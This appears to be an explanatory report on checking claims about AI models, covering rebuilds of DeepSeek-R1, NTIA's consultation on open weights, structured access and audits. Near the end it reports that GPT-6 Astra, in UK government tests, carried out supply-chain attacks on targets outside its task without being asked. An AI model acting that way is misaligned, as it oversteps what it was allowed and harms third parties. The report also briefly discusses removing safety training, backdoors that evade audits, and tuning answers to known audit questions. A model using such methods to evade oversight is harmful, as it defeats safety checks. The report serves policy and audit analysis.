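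Closed models are common enough for such rules to matter, though their exact share of published research is unclear. Michaelov and colleagues cite several surveys that found the use of closed models to be common and in many cases growing. For *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) collected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that applied language models to software engineering, and they write that such studies often rely on closed models and unstable interfaces. In sociology, Stoltz and colleagues report that published work has so far made little use of language models.

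In a smaller study described by Baltes and colleagues, Angermeir's team examined 85 papers about language models from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI's models and provided artefacts, so at least 21% of the 85 relied on a closed model. The team could run the artefacts of only five, and could not fully reproduce the results of any.

Thirteen of the 18 papers failed because their artefacts were too incomplete to run, so open weights would not have helped them. The other five ran but gave different results. A change in OpenAI's models could explain the differences, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of them. If those five papers had used open-weight models, the team could have repeated each experiment on the original version and ruled out a change in the model.

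## Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1: checking how a model was trained

Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's weights can repeat experiments on it for years, but they can't use the weights alone to check the developer's claims about how it was trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made striking claims about how it had trained its model DeepSeek-R1. It published the weights but not the training data or code, and many teams then tried to rebuild the model from the company's description.

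### What DeepSeek released and claimed

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens of it, before answering. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model that anyone could already download. DeepSeek published two versions: R1-Zero, a research version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and R1, a version for ordinary users that also learned from examples. It also released code for running both versions, along with six smaller models that it had distilled from R1 by training them to imitate R1's answers.

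*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the training method, but outsiders had neither the full set of questions DeepSeek had used nor the program that ran the training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's behaviour, could describe the training data only as coming "from unknown sources".

Other researchers wanted to test the claim that reinforcement learning alone can teach a model to reason at length. The low cost also needed checking. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the base model, while rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions.

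### How R1-Zero learned

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before they use reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped the examples for R1-Zero. They gave V3-Base questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and coding tasks, and asked it to write its reasoning first and its answer second. For each question, the training program:

1. collects 16 answers from the current model
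2. gives each answer a reward for being correct and another for having the right format
3. compares each answer's reward with the average of the 16
4. adjusts the weights so that above-average answers become more likely

Step 3 compares the answers using the formula A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Counting only the reward for correctness, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. The individual steps of the working are not marked.

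Guo and colleagues found that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. In one example, an intermediate version interrupted its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Guo and colleagues used "aha moment" for a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait", which they took as a sign that it had developed a new way of reasoning by itself.

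### Open-R1

Hugging Face began rebuilding R1 about a week after its release. The team's first progress report, *Open-R1*, identified the missing pieces as the training pipeline and the synthetic data, which a model had written. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists the team's three planned stages as distilling smaller models from R1, repeating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally repeating the whole process.

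The team made the most visible progress on distillation. It published a data set and reported that models trained on it matched DeepSeek's own distilled models, according to a copy of the project's news on Ecosyste.ms. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's distillation recipe works, but not evidence about how R1 learned to reason, because R1 generated the solutions that the smaller models imitated.

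Hugging Face seems never to have finished its full rebuild. The team still describes it as a work in progress in the project's code repository, *Open R1*. About a year after the project began, Ecosyste.ms recorded that nobody had changed the code for seven months.

### Smaller rebuilds

Other groups tried the reinforcement learning itself, mostly on much smaller models. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was a low-cost attempt, and a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) ran a similar project, SimpleRL-Reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, then the best result for an open rebuild of its kind.

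That result is in tension with DeepSeek's experience. In the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company reports that early tests on models of seven and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME problems, and it advises others to start with large models. Yet after DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in maths, scored 22.3%, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. A base model's prior training may therefore matter as much as its size. DeepSeek reached only 47.0% with a general model of 32 billion parameters, while a model of the same size that it distilled from R1 scored 72.6%.

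*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a May 2025 survey of these projects, reports that teams using similar methods and open data reached performance comparable to R1's. This supports the claim that the published recipe is enough to reach that performance. But several recipes can lead to the same score, so a successful rebuild can't show that DeepSeek used the one it described.

### Was the "aha moment" already there?

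A model can learn to write "wait" from its pretraining data, which may include people correcting themselves on maths forums. Reinforcement learning would then make the behaviour more common rather than create it. Because DeepSeek had published the weights of both the base model and R1-Zero, others could compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested V3-Base on 500 maths questions using DeepSeek's prompt. The model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often on the same questions, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

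Smaller rebuilds mostly found that self-checking developed gradually. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that a model trained on logic puzzles was checking its own work by the tenth step, and that words such as "check" and "verify" then became steadily more common over 1,800 steps. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking at first and a gradual increase afterwards. Most rebuilds reported self-reflection after reinforcement learning, according to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), though one group found it before training began.

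Counting words is a crude measure of reflection, since a model can write "wait" and then carry on exactly as before. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) instead used GPT-4o to mark where the model's answers revised a method or verified a result. That is closer to what people mean by reflection, although it relies on a closed model as the judge.

In the supplement, DeepSeek reports that its count of reflective words, from a list that three people had compiled, grew five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

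Longer answers may be a simpler explanation for part of that late spike. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and Guo and colleagues write that answers became much longer as a result. Longer answers contain more of most words, including "wait". Dividing the count of "wait" by answer length would show how much of the rise remains. Outsiders can't do this for the steps around 8,200, because DeepSeek published only the final weights of R1-Zero, not its earlier checkpoints.

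The evidence so far favours a weaker version of DeepSeek's claim. Reinforcement learning greatly improved V3-Base's accuracy and made it check its work more often, but the model probably already did some checking before that training. DeepSeek has partly accepted this, writing in the supplement that V3-Base had been "exposed to a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which means worked solutions on the web.

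Researchers still disagree about where reflection comes from. In its review of earlier work, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites several studies that found reflection in base models, but also a report of self-verification emerging in a model with about a trillion parameters. A model that large may behave differently from the small ones used in most rebuilds, and few outsiders can afford to test this.

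### Checking the training cost

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 itself in the supplement, in September 2025. The figures assume that a company rents Nvidia H800 processors at $2 an hour:

| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

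The figures are consistent with the rest of the supplement, where DeepSeek says it trained R1-Zero on 512 processors for about 198 hours (512 × 198 ≈ 101,000). Outsiders can also roughly check whether they are plausible. Training used 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all, which leaves about 69 seconds of processor time for the model to write each answer and learn from it. Anyone who runs R1-Zero on similar processors can measure how long it takes to write an answer. If writing alone took ten minutes of processor time, the published processor time would have to be wrong.

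A test like this can't uncover work that DeepSeek left out of the table. The company says it first experimented with a smaller model on a different type of processor, and the table includes no hours for that. The table also excludes the base model. Including the base model brings the total to about $6.3 million, and the $294,000 that made headlines is less than 5% of that.

### What peer review added

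Nature published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American. Its referees could download the model, which put them in a better position than those who had reviewed AlphaFold 3 without its code. One R1 referee, Lewis Tunstall, worked at Hugging Face, which had been rebuilding R1 since January.

After the referees' comments, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and gave more detail about its training data and safety. In the supplement, it also warns that the engaging, first-person style of R1's reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own choices and might lead users to trust the model too much. Human annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's reasoning to sound more natural, and a language model then used these rewrites as examples to rewrite more. Researchers who study how often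 R1 writes "wait" are partly studying the annotators' taste, so R1-Zero is the better model to study.

The referees also asked whether DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI's models. In January, media reports had suggested that people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on those models' outputs. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many of their answers.

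Two details in the supplement support DeepSeek's denial. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also improved Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1. Outsiders can test the July date by prompting V3-Base about later events, but this test could miss a small set of later documents in the training data. Neither detail rules out that training on answers from older OpenAI models helped.

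Tunstall told the magazine that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' rebuilds suggested it hadn't needed to. Outsiders probably can't establish more than this without the data, because a rebuild can remove the reason to suspect copying but can't rule it out.

Even the expanded description of the data leaves a puzzle. Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, with 32 questions each, amounted to 1.6 passes through the training data:

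10,400 × 32 ÷ 1.6 = 208,000 questions

Yet the supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 with a set of bug-fixing problems that the table seems to omit. At that size, training would have made about four passes through the data. The list may describe a later data set that DeepSeek used for R1, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. The discrepancy matters little to whether the method works, but a team trying to repeat the run would have to guess the size of the data set.

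Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also scored DeepSeek's disclosures, giving it zero on each of the first ten questions, which cover where the data came from and who produced it. Some of these, such as how much annotators earned, have little to do with reproducibility, but others, such as which public data sets DeepSeek used, matter a lot. DeepSeek did earn points for explaining how and why it used models to write training data. The Nature paper still drew a published critique from a specialist in AI governance, who asks in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* which criteria should apply when companies present large models as scientific achievements.

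### What a fully open model adds

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its OLMo models with their training text, training code and intermediate checkpoints. If DeepSeek had done the same, researchers could have investigated the "aha moment" further. They could have searched the training text for people correcting themselves, and asked each checkpoint the same questions to find out when the model began correcting itself. Most convincingly, they could have removed the self-corrections from the text, retrained the model and checked whether it still corrected itself.

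*Inherited, Not Invented* traces the word "wait" through different branches of one base model's pretraining to find where it entered. It also compares models trained by reinforcement learning alone with models trained on written-out reasoning. Such a study is possible only when a developer keeps and shares the branches.

Open data also helps outsiders check whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, which they could not determine for Llama 4. DeepSeek searched its training data for sequences of about ten tokens that also appeared in the tests, and removed about six million texts from the maths data alone. It admits that this method misses paraphrases. Outsiders can search OLMo's training text for paraphrased test questions, but with V3-Base they have to trust DeepSeek's filter.

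Repeating the whole training is a different matter. At $2 an hour, V3-Base's $6 million would pay for three million processor-hours, which would keep the 512 processors that trained R1-Zero busy for eight months. The largest OLMo models are cheaper because they have only 32 billion parameters. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. If a 32-billion model learns from about six trillion, a rough estimate of its cost is:

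(32 × 6) ÷ (37 × 14.8) × $6 million ≈ $2 million

A government or a large company can afford two million dollars, but the students in the Reproducibility Challenge cannot. With the checkpoints, however, a team that wants to test only the reinforcement learning can start from the finished base model. For R1-Zero, reinforcement learning cost $202,000, about 3% of the total.

Even a full re-run of OLMo's training would not settle anything about R1, because R1's base model, V3-Base, is far larger than OLMo and was trained on different text. OLMo can show only that a base model of its size picks up self-correction from certain kinds of text.

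### What counts as open source

DeepSeek's supporters often called R1 open source, and whether it qualifies depends partly on its training data. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to release data they have no right to share.

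R1 falls short of even this. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, a contributor pointed out that DeepSeek had published neither the required information about its data nor the code that processed the data and trained the model. The definition requires code that gives "the full specification of how the data was processed and filtered". OLMo passed when the Initiative tested its criteria.

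Critics of the definition, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, think its requirements are too weak. Programmers need source code to understand and rebuild ordinary software. The critics argue that training data serves much of the same purpose for a trained model, so a model without its data is like a program without its source code. They also worry that companies will describe their data vaguely and still claim the label, because it is hard to judge whether an outsider could build something "substantially equivalent".

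The Initiative replies that many developers can't legally hand over their data. The law may let a hospital train a model on its patients' records but not publish them, and similar limits apply to copyrighted books and web pages. If open-source AI required all the data, it could exist only where the data can legally be shared, which would largely exclude medicine. The Initiative also argues that people can adapt a model by fine-tuning its weights, without the original data.

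The two sides are partly defending different freedoms. Fine-tuning is enough for a company that wants to adapt a model for its own customers, so the Initiative's compromise causes it little trouble. The compromise is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check a claim about training, because a team with only a description of the data can reimplement the training but not re-run it. If the team's model turns out differently, the cause may be the original developer's method or the text the team collected in place of the missing data.

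## The US consultation on open model weights and the debate since

Outsiders could study DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek had published its weights, though it did not release the training data. A year earlier, the US government had asked whether companies should be free to publish the weights of capable models. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the job.

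NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on 26 February 2024. It received 332 comments and reported to the president in July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). A dual-use model has ordinary uses but could also help someone do serious harm, for example by designing a weapon or attacking computer networks. The executive order limited the term to models with at least tens of billions of parameters.

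Developers had already faced the same question. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, each version larger than the last, while research partners studied its biases and how to detect text it generated.

### What NTIA asked about checking

NTIA included a version of the verification argument in the background to its questions, writing that researchers and journals had supported open science, including the sharing of "research artifacts like the data and code required to reproduce results". One of the journals it cited was Nature, which ten weeks later published the AlphaFold 3 paper without code.

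NTIA's questions hardly followed this up. The agency asked how open models could help scientific research and whether anybody had a way to test or verify weights. It also asked which parts of a model need to be available, "and to whom", for people to evaluate or certify it. That wording leaves room for structured access, because the answer might be a short list of auditors. NTIA did not ask whether outsiders need the weights to confirm what a developer has published about its model.

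NTIA gave checking a bigger role in its final report, mostly as a way to hold companies accountable. It called weights, along with data and source code, a critical part of any accountability regime, and said that outsiders with the weights could more easily audit a model and validate the developer's own safety checks. In its discussion of research, it said that open models increase "independent research reproduction and validation", as well as collaboration and experiments with new algorithms.

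NTIA also claimed that access to weights is necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for the most thorough kind. "Most" is too strong, since testers can check benchmark scores through a hosted service. Testers do need the weights to inspect a model's internals or retrain it, but a company could give a few trusted people that access without releasing the weights publicly.

### Why weights are harder to release than code

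When researchers find a bug in published code, its developers can correct it, and most users will want the new version. The bug in the official word2vec program did little harm beyond giving people worse word vectors. Releasing the weights of a capable model can do more damage, and a correction may not help.

NTIA described three consequences of publishing weights:

- Users can adapt the model in ways its developer never planned.
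- The developer can no longer see or control what people do with it. Websites can take the file down, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on, as happened with LLaMA.
- Users can run the model on their own computers. This protects confidential data, such as medical records, and also makes misuse harder to notice.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, but users who have the weights can undo this safety training by training the model further. People also get around the safeguards on closed models, but the owner can watch for this, block accounts and improve the filters.

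Releasing a corrected version of a model doesn't prevent misuse of the original. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that a software update usually makes a program work better for its user, while a safety update to a model often removes something it could do. Someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose therefore has good reason to keep the old version.

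Irreversibility is mainly a reason to wait, because a company can release withheld weights later but can't take back released ones. Seger and colleagues accordingly argue that some models will be too risky to release "at least initially". But a company that waits can release a model later only if it preserves it. When OpenAI finally retired Codex, researchers permanently lost the chance to re-run their experiments.

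Because the release of weights can't be undone, safety tests also have to cover what others could do to the model. Seger and colleagues warn that a model that behaves safely on its owner's servers may not do so once other people can modify it. Testers therefore need to retrain the model themselves and test the results before a company publishes its weights. This requires deep access to the closed model, so even a decision to release a model openly depends on structured access beforehand.

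### What release adds to the risk

Published weights can't be recalled, but that alone doesn't show that publishing them is dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much worse a given harm is with an open model than without it, which they call the model's marginal risk. Several of the 25 authors had already argued for reproducible research, including Pineau, then at Meta; Peter Henderson, who led the HalfCheetah study; and Kapoor and Narayanan, who had criticised the withdrawal of Codex.

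They propose assessing each kind of misuse in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how serious the harm already is without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the assessments incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk, not that the studies were wrong. For example, a study may show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but this is little evidence of added risk if a search engine gives the same information.

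They also assessed two cases themselves and reached opposite conclusions. Open image generators had greatly increased the production of fake sexual images of real people, because users can train such a model on pictures of one person and run it on a phone or laptop. Defences were weak, so they judged the marginal risk considerable. They judged it low for programs that automatically find security holes in software, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI to find and repair the same holes. This judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

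Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only known risks and doesn't weigh the harm of releasing a model against the benefit, so it can't determine whether to release one.

NTIA also used marginal risk, comparing open models with closed models, older technology such as search engines, and open models that were already public. The last comparison makes sense for a single decision, since blocking a release achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available. But it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new open model raises the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10% over the one before, each release looks almost harmless, but after ten releases the number is about 2.6 times as large (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). NTIA partly guarded against this by saying that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

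### Monitor now, restrict later if necessary

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. At the time, it thought no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It warned that this might change as models got better at multi-step reasoning. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented the report as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

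It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks crossed them. An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask who could build a weapon with a model's help, from people with a specialised doctorate down to the average adult, and how easily they could get the materials. If a model helped only people with doctorates, and only heavily regulated suppliers sold the materials, officials would do nothing. If it helped someone with a master's degree build a weapon from materials anyone could legally order from a specialist supplier, they would consider restricting either the model or the materials. Restricting only the materials would leave researchers free to study the weights.

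NTIA noted that, under this plan, the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly test models that are already public. It suggested watching the strongest closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway", the time officials have to respond before a new ability becomes available to everyone.

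This gave NTIA its own reason to support structured access. The agency wanted the government to help independent researchers study certain closed models, and to require audits of some of them where the law allowed. The purpose was to predict the risks of future open models, but the same access would let researchers check companies' claims about their closed ones.

### Research without release

Seger and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, think that developers can provide many of the benefits of open weights in less risky ways. They suggest several for outside testing:

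- **Staged release.** The developer offers progressively larger versions through a service and watches how people use each one.
- **Gated download.** Vetted researchers receive the weights and run the model on their own machines. A leak would make the model public.
- **A research interface.** Researchers use the model on the developer's servers, with more freedom than ordinary customers have.
- **Bounties.** The developer pays members of the public who report new safety problems. In OpenAI's trial for ChatGPT, people sent in more than 1,500 reports for prizes worth $20,000 in total, but OpenAI said the reports contained few problems that its own testers had missed.

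How well these options replace open weights depends on the research. Seger and colleagues say that measuring a model's abilities often requires only its answers. Studying how to make models follow human preferences usually requires fine-tuning, which a service can allow, and studying a model's internal calculations requires nearly full access. In 2023 they thought that public weights would not yet help much with such work on the largest models, because the methods could not handle models of that size. This reason for withholding weights becomes weaker as the methods improve.

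In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed the kinds of access used in published safety research and interviewed researchers about what they needed. They found that poor access often limited research but that needs differed widely between fields, and they recommended that companies build research interfaces to match. Seger and colleagues describe a case where researchers studying the effect of fine-tuning could not compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3. The researchers did not know whether the two models had started from the same base, which OpenAI could have documented in one sentence.

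A research interface has an advantage over open weights for people without much hardware, because the developer supplies the computing power. But developers had made little progress on providing deeper access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) argued that companies' ordinary interfaces did not allow much of the work that outside evaluation requires, and listed the conflict between access and companies' fears of theft and misuse as unsolved.

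Kapoor and colleagues repeat the complaint that companies retire models researchers rely on, and add that safety filters can make some studies impossible. One team wanted a model to imitate how people behave online, including when they are abusive, and most closed models would have suppressed the abusive answers. A company could solve both problems with an unfiltered research interface that keeps old versions available, but it would have to keep paying to run it, whereas researchers who have the weights can run the model themselves.

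They also accept that weights aren't enough for research that needs the training data, such as a study of whether a model exaggerates the biases in that data. For such research, an auditor who can see the data on the company's premises may learn more than somebody who downloads the weights.

### What queries can't show

An auditor's findings depend heavily on the kind of access the company allows. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds:

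| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | the model's answers to any input | benchmark tests, attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | more efficient searches for harmful answers |
| De facto white-box | the power to run any analysis on the model, without copying it | fine-tuning, study of the model's internal calculations |
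| White-box | the whole model, including its weights | the same, plus keeping a copy |
| Outside-the-box | code, training data, documents, the company's own test results | checks on how the company built and tested the model |

By early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly worked with black-box access. The main problem is that nobody can try every input. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 of the requests that users might send. An auditor who tries 1,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen:

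1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

Auditors are more likely to find bad behaviour if they choose requests that seem likely to cause it, but the results then depend on their ideas about what causes it. A model can also contain a backdoor, which makes it behave badly when given a secret phrase that an auditor would be very unlikely to guess.

Auditors who can only query a model also can't separate its behavior from the effects of the filters around it, a problem Meta's researchers had with GPT-3. This matters if a company later publishes the weights, because the filters won't come with them. Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows the auditors' questions can change its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

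*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence of how the actual system will behave in practice. An audit that examined only a company's documents might describe a different version from the one people use. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since they want deeper access in addition to queries.

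Casper and colleagues' categories show how close structured access could come to release. An auditor with de facto white-box access could do everything on their list that a person with the weights could do, except copy the weights. If the company also provided its training data and code, the auditor could check more than people who download most open-weight models can. In principle, then, structured access can give people who check a result the artefacts behind it, as the verification argument requires. But the argument also requires these people to be independent of the authors.

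### Who chooses the checker

Anyone who doubts a claim about an open-weight model can test it without permission. Under structured access, the company whose claims need checking has usually decided who gets access.

Seger and colleagues admit this problem with their own proposal, warning that a company could choose an "easy" or "friendly" auditor, and that companies with too many applicants may favour researchers they know or expect to be useful. The resulting bias could be large even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors independently examine the same model, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. The chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%. A company that publicised only the cleanest report could therefore usually pick one that missed the fault, much as Meta could pick its best private version for Chatbot Arena.

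A company can limit researchers' independence even if it did not choose them. Seger and colleagues call it "independence by permissions" when outsiders work freely, but on questions the company has selected by deciding what they may see. Researchers may also not know what to ask for. If a company has noticed a strange result in an early checkpoint, outsiders who have never heard of that checkpoint won't request it.

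One remedy is to have an outside body approve applicants instead of the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes giving this job to universities, governments or civil society organisations, and expects them to help in return for wider participation. Seger and colleagues suggest a similar governing body, and want governments to consider compulsory audits for large and potentially dangerous models, so that companies can't shop around for auditors. Either arrangement would make it harder for a company to pick its critics, but the company would still decide how much access they get unless the same body set that too.

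Selecting who gets access to a model can also shut out whole groups. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports structured access but raises the question of how to keep it from entrenching inequalities between institutions. Meta's screening for OPT-175B could entrench them because it favoured applicants with earlier publications.

### Who can check the checker

When two teams disagree about G-Mixup, a third can download the code and try it. A reader who doubts an auditor's report on a closed model usually can't check it this way, because that would require the company's permission, the same version of the model, and the same filter settings.

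Some of this is easy to fix. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used, so that readers don't mistake a week of queries for a full inspection. Auditors could also publish their questions, scoring rules and the model's answers so that readers could recalculate the results, as Haibe-Kains and colleagues had wanted to do with Google's breast-cancer scores. A company could keep the tested version for a few years and let a second team, which it did not choose, repeat a sample of the tests.

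Findings on dangerous subjects are harder to check. An auditor who finds that a model can help make a poison can't publish the full answers, so the public sees only a score and a general description. Another qualified body, such as a government laboratory in a different country, could still repeat the test in private. If it got the same result, that would be good evidence, but everyone else would have to trust both bodies.

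Structured access therefore only partly satisfies the verification argument, because it lets somebody independent check a result but doesn't let everyone who doubts it try it for themselves, as Pineau's students relied on doing. An independent check seems enough for a company's claim that its model refuses to help with poisons, because a second laboratory can repeat the test and open checking would create the danger. It is a poor substitute for openness when a paper reports a new training method for an ordinary model, since openness carries little risk there and outsiders may notice mistakes that the chosen auditors did not think to look for.

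### Washington changes course

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order when he returned to office in January 2025. NTIA had considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. The White House chose to promote openness in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan left the decision to release a model to the developer and assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

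In the plan, the White House argued, much as Pineau had, that open models are essential for academic research because rigorous experiments often depend on a model's weights and training data. It also argued that open models let start-ups avoid depending on one supplier and let businesses keep sensitive data to themselves, and that American models might become the world's standard. Only the research argument depends on access to training data. Most companies that publish weights keep that data private, and the plan did not require them to release it.

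The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more cautious. It recognised that open weights help researchers, especially those with few resources, but warned that developers can't recall released weights, that users can remove the models' safeguards more easily, and that people can run the models where nobody is monitoring.

It is uncertain how long NTIA's "runway" lasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its measure combines many benchmarks, so the lag for a particular skill could be much longer or shorter. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 58 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmark organisation Artificial Analysis, while Xiaomi said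 its new open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3. Converting that difference of about 12 points into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 46 on the same version of the index.

If the delay is about three months, officials have little time to collect evidence, agree that the evidence has crossed a threshold and pass a rule. An American rule would also not bind Xiaomi, a Chinese company. NTIA had already written in 2024 that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries with capable developers did not restrict weights too.

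### Limits on cyber abilities

By September 2026, developers were restricting access to models' abilities as well as their weights. That month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The version for other customers refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

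As a result, most researchers cannot check one of OpenAI's main claims, that the model is the best available at cybersecurity. They can query the public version, but it would score far below the version OpenAI described because of its refusals. But it would be hard to ask OpenAI to open the full version to everyone, because the better the model is at cybersecurity, the more damage it could do in the wrong hands.

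The UK government's AI Security Institute did get to test a version with fewer restrictions. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the tests, which used simulated networks. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) without being asked, against targets outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

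Those figures are a good argument for structured access, since ordinary users could not have produced them. But ordinary users can't repeat the tests either, which is a weakness of structured access. A rate measured in simulation may depend on how the testers worded the task and built the network, and outsiders can examine those choices only if the institute publishes them.

The result doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the risk from automated searches for security holes, which concerned open models in early 2024. But they had assumed that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and Astra is a good reason to repeat their assessment. Restricting Astra to trusted testers may give defenders better access until an open-weight model can do the same.

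### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the pace of model development, and seek international cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

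An evaluator inside a company could in principle get what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. They could read training logs as engineers write them, compare the company's published account with its code, and see tests the company decided not to report. An evaluator inside DeepSeek could have established how many questions R1-Zero learned from, which outsiders could only try to infer from inconsistent numbers.

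The pledges are meant to make dangerous models safer, and reproducing published research is at most a by-product. How much they also help with verification depends on their terms. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish is closer to an internal reviewer than an independent checker. One who works there for years may come to share the staff's assumptions and find it hard to criticise colleagues. Companies could reduce both problems by letting another organisation appoint and pay the evaluators, rotating them, and agreeing in advance that they may publish unfavourable findings.

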